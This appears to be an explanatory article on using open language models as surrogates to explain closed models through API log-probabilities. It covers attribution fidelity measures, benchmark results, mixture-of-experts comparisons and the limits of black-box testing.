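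The most direct measurement comes from *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, which develops the Llama models. The paper tested how well measurements on one model, the surrogate, predict the same measurements on another, the target. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

### What log-probabilities reveal about the last layer

Customers use a proprietary model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens.

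Let z be the residual stream at the last position after the final layer, already rescaled, and let u(t) be the column of the final matrix for token t. The token's logit is z · u(t), and the softmax function turns it into

log P(t) = z · u(t) − C

C depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so an outsider can't work it out from a few log-probabilities. But it is the same for every token and cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

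ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · [ u(true) − u(false) ] = z · v

This difference, the log-odds, is a linear readout of z along the direction v that separates "true" from "false". The outsider learns the product of z and v, but neither z nor v itself. The study adds up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the relationship slightly nonlinear.

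Removing a sentence from the prompt changes z by some amount Δz. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in the log-odds:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence) = Δz · v

Suppose two models read "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Southbound drivers pay a toll." They then have to say whether it is "true" or "false" that the bridge has a toll. The probabilities in the table are invented.

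| | Model A: P(true), P(false) | Log-odds | Model B: P(true), P(false) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90, 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.88, 0.06 | 2.69 |
| Without the toll sentence | 0.30, 0.60 | −0.69 | 0.80, 0.10 | 2.08 |
| Attribution of the sentence | | 3.58 | | 0.61 |

Both models answer "true" with similar confidence, but model A's answer depends on the sentence, while model B's probably comes from information about the toll in its training data.

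### Four measures of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity, all using r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers explained by a straight-line fit to another set. S is the surrogate, T is the target, and m is an internal measurement for each removed sentence, such as the attention it receives or the length of Δz.

| Fidelity | Formula | Access required |
|---|---|---|
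| Prediction | r²(ℓ of S, ℓ of T) | Log-probabilities of both |
| Attribution | r²(Δℓ of S, Δℓ of T) | Log-probabilities of both |
| Mechanistic | r²(m of S, m of T) | Activations of both |
| Cross-level | r²(m of S, Δℓ of T) | Activations of S, log-probabilities of T |

If a linear map turned the surrogate's final vectors into the target's and also matched the two models' readout directions, the log-odds would be proportional and r² would be 1. A low r² rules out that relationship but not looser similarities.

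The researchers ran five open models themselves: four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six more through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. They count all six as closed, but anyone can download the Llama models, so only 15 of the 30 open-to-closed pairs have a proprietary target. The table gives medians over all 30 pairs.

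| Test | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage) | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, removing single words instead of sentences | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI (whether a statement follows from a text), three versions | 0.410–0.475 | 0.203–0.239 |
| RACE (reading comprehension with four options) | 0.751 | 0.314 |

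ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their values use a generalization of r² and aren't directly comparable with the others. Attribution fidelity depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. On BoolQ, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.555, and the smallest Qwen model was a poor match for every other model.

Hosted models don't always return the same numbers for the same prompt, and this noise limits attribution fidelity to about 0.95 for an open surrogate and either GPT model. A lower bound comes from shuffling one model's attributions among comparable parts of different prompts. This still left a median of 0.175, mostly because removing the question affects all models in a similar way. For passage sentences alone, shuffling left only 0.017, compared with a real median of 0.365 for open-to-closed pairs. The models therefore agree about the content of the passage far more than they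 would by chance, though their agreement is still far below the limit set by noise.

### Similar attention, different attributions

Attention patterns agreed closely among the five open models, with a median of 0.904 on BoolQ. Yet a surrogate's attention explained only about 0.1% of the variation in a closed model's attributions, partly because attention weights can't be negative, while attributions can be positive or negative depending on which answer they favor. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign, attention explained 20% of the variation across all parts of the prompt and 12–14% for passage sentences. Similar attention maps are therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same information.

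The length of Δz was a better predictor of the size of another model's attributions. It explained 42.5% of the variation for passage sentences but only 10.8% over the whole prompt, because removing an instruction moves the final vector a lot but barely changes the answer. Instructions also inflate the agreement between open models on the length of Δz, which was 0.843 over the whole prompt and 0.599 for passage sentences.

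### Why the gap can reverse

The medians of 0.669 for answers and 0.404 for reasons aren't on the same scale, so comparing them doesn't show that models agree more about answers than about reasons. BoolQ's log-odds form two clusters, one for each correct answer. Suppose two models average +10 when the answer is "true" and −10 when it is "false", with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 3). If both answers are equally common, r² is 0.84, even though the models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each cluster. An attribution compares two versions of the same question, so the distance between the clusters cancels out.

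The next table shows what happens to the open-to-closed medians when the correct answer is held fixed.

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models correctly answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both models correctly answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Holding the answer fixed nearly eliminates the gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity, and keeping only the prompts that both models answer correctly reverses it. The reversal is partly due to selecting those prompts, which removes all log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower r². The study therefore doesn't establish that models generally agree less about reasons than about answers. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since ranking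 the 55 pairs of models by it gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

### When an open model finds the right sentence

Agreement varied widely between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues calculated how strongly Qwen2.5-14B's answer depends on any single passage sentence. In the third of prompts with the strongest dependence, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other prompts. Choosing a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. Pairs of hosted models typically matched each other on 78% of these prompts, so Qwen was about as good a guide to GPT-4o as another hosted model.

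The surrogate is less helpful for explaining "false" answers and a hosted model's mistakes, where an explanation would be most useful. It answered "true" on over 80% of the prompts in that top third, usually because one sentence in the passage stated the fact. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which removing sentences can't reveal. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both in only 40–49% of the top third, so an open model is a poor guide to a closed model's mistakes unless it makes the same ones.

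### Does a mixture-of-experts model match better?

Llama 4 Maverick is the study's only open MoE model, and the study doesn't test whether it is a better surrogate for the proprietary models than dense models are. The highest agreement in predictions between any two families was 0.852, between GPT-4o and the dense Llama 3.3 70B, so Maverick can't be a better surrogate than the best dense model by that measure.

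The study shows how well two dense surrogates explain Maverick and the other hosted models. For each surrogate, the table covers passage sentences from the one-third of prompts where that surrogate's answer depends most on a single sentence. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an MoE model because Google describes the Gemini 2.5 family that way.

| Target | Design | Same top sentence, Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Same top sentence, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Attribution r², Qwen | Attribution r², Llama |
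|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dense | 86 | 82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dense | 86 | 84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MoE | 81 | 81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | MoE | 83 | 81 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 82 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 76 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The dense surrogates explained the MoE targets almost as well as the dense targets, so expert routing seems to have little effect on which sentence a model relies on. But the comparison doesn't isolate routing, because Maverick also differs from the older Llamas in its training, which used about 22 trillion tokens of multimodal data according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

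Models from the same developer don't necessarily respond alike to prompt changes either. When Chlenski and colleagues tried ten alternative system prompts on ANLI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely in their predictions (0.840) but hardly at all in how the new prompts shifted those predictions (0.095). Noise in their outputs could explain some of this.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) offers more evidence that dense models can explain an MoE model at this level. The study uses small open models to explain expensive ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its method fits a simple model to the small model's answers on 1,000 altered versions of a prompt, then checks how well that simple model predicts the expensive model's answers. Small dense Qwen models passed the study's screening for DeepSeek-V3 in sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short text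 generation.

Liu and colleagues report that explanations made with a small model achieve over 90% of the fidelity of those made with the expensive model itself. But they screen out small models that fall short of 90%, as well as prompts on which the two models disagree. Their measure is also more lenient than attribution fidelity. If the expensive model's answer stays the same in 85% of the altered prompts, an explanation that always predicts that answer is right 85% of the time, whichever words it highlights.

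Low attribution fidelity is evidence against a shared mechanism, but even perfect agreement on attributions can't establish one. In Arora and colleagues' recall task, corrupting the first letter ruined the answers of both the attention model and Mamba, although their mechanisms differ.

### The limits of testing through an API

Log-odds require a small set of possible answers, so the Meta study covers only classification. Explanations of free-form text are much harder to check. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which tests its method on GPT-4o mini, calls the problem ill-posed because there is no ground truth for the model's internal computation.

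Human judgment doesn't settle whether two models agree for the same reasons. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) compared explanations made with an open Qwen model to those made by querying GPT-4o mini. The Qwen explanations were closer to the words people had marked as influential. That makes them more plausible to people but doesn't show that GPT-4o mini relied on those words.

Missing data is another weakness. The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing from the list. Chlenski and colleagues left out those cases. When they filled in extreme values instead, open-to-closed attribution fidelity on BoolQ fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They reasonably call this drop an artifact, since the filled-in values accounted for 81% of the variance in GPT-4.1's attributions. But the main result still omits many cases where the closed models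 were most confident.

A hosted model can also change between experiments. Gemini returned identical results in five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers can't reliably attribute a closed service's behavior to its language model, because they can't separate the model from the rest of the system.

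The study excludes Claude and the GPT-5 family on the grounds that they expose no log-probabilities. That claim is too broad for the GPT-5 family. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports getting some from GPT-5.1, and *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting them from both versions with reasoning turned off. But testing without reasoning would leave out the text these models otherwise write before answering, and that text may determine the answer.

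### What a developer could test

A developer could settle much more without releasing any weights. The easiest step would be to repeat the Meta study internally on a fixed version of a current model, using log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This would fill in the missing data, rule out changes to the model between runs, and make it possible to include Claude.

Comparing mechanisms would require intervening inside the models. Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini shows that a company can publish results based on a proprietary model's activations. Outside researchers could write down predictions based on open models, and the developer could test those predictions and publish only the scores. One prediction might be that masking the 5% of attention heads with the highest retrieval scores destroys recall of a hidden sentence, while masking random heads does not.

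Kale and colleagues' crossed assay would be an especially good choice because it works in both transformers and hybrids. The developer could report the results by relative depth without revealing the number or type of layers.

To show whether a difference comes from the closed model's architecture, the developer would also have to publish the same measurements for a controlled pair of dense and MoE models.

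Outsiders can try a weaker test on any model whose API returns log-probabilities, which is to look for errors that a particular mechanism would cause. For example, induction heads wrongly predict "Dursley" in place of "Potter". A researcher could write similar texts with invented names and measure the log-odds of the wrong name against the right one. A closed model could make this error without having induction heads, so finding the error would only make it more likely that the model has them.
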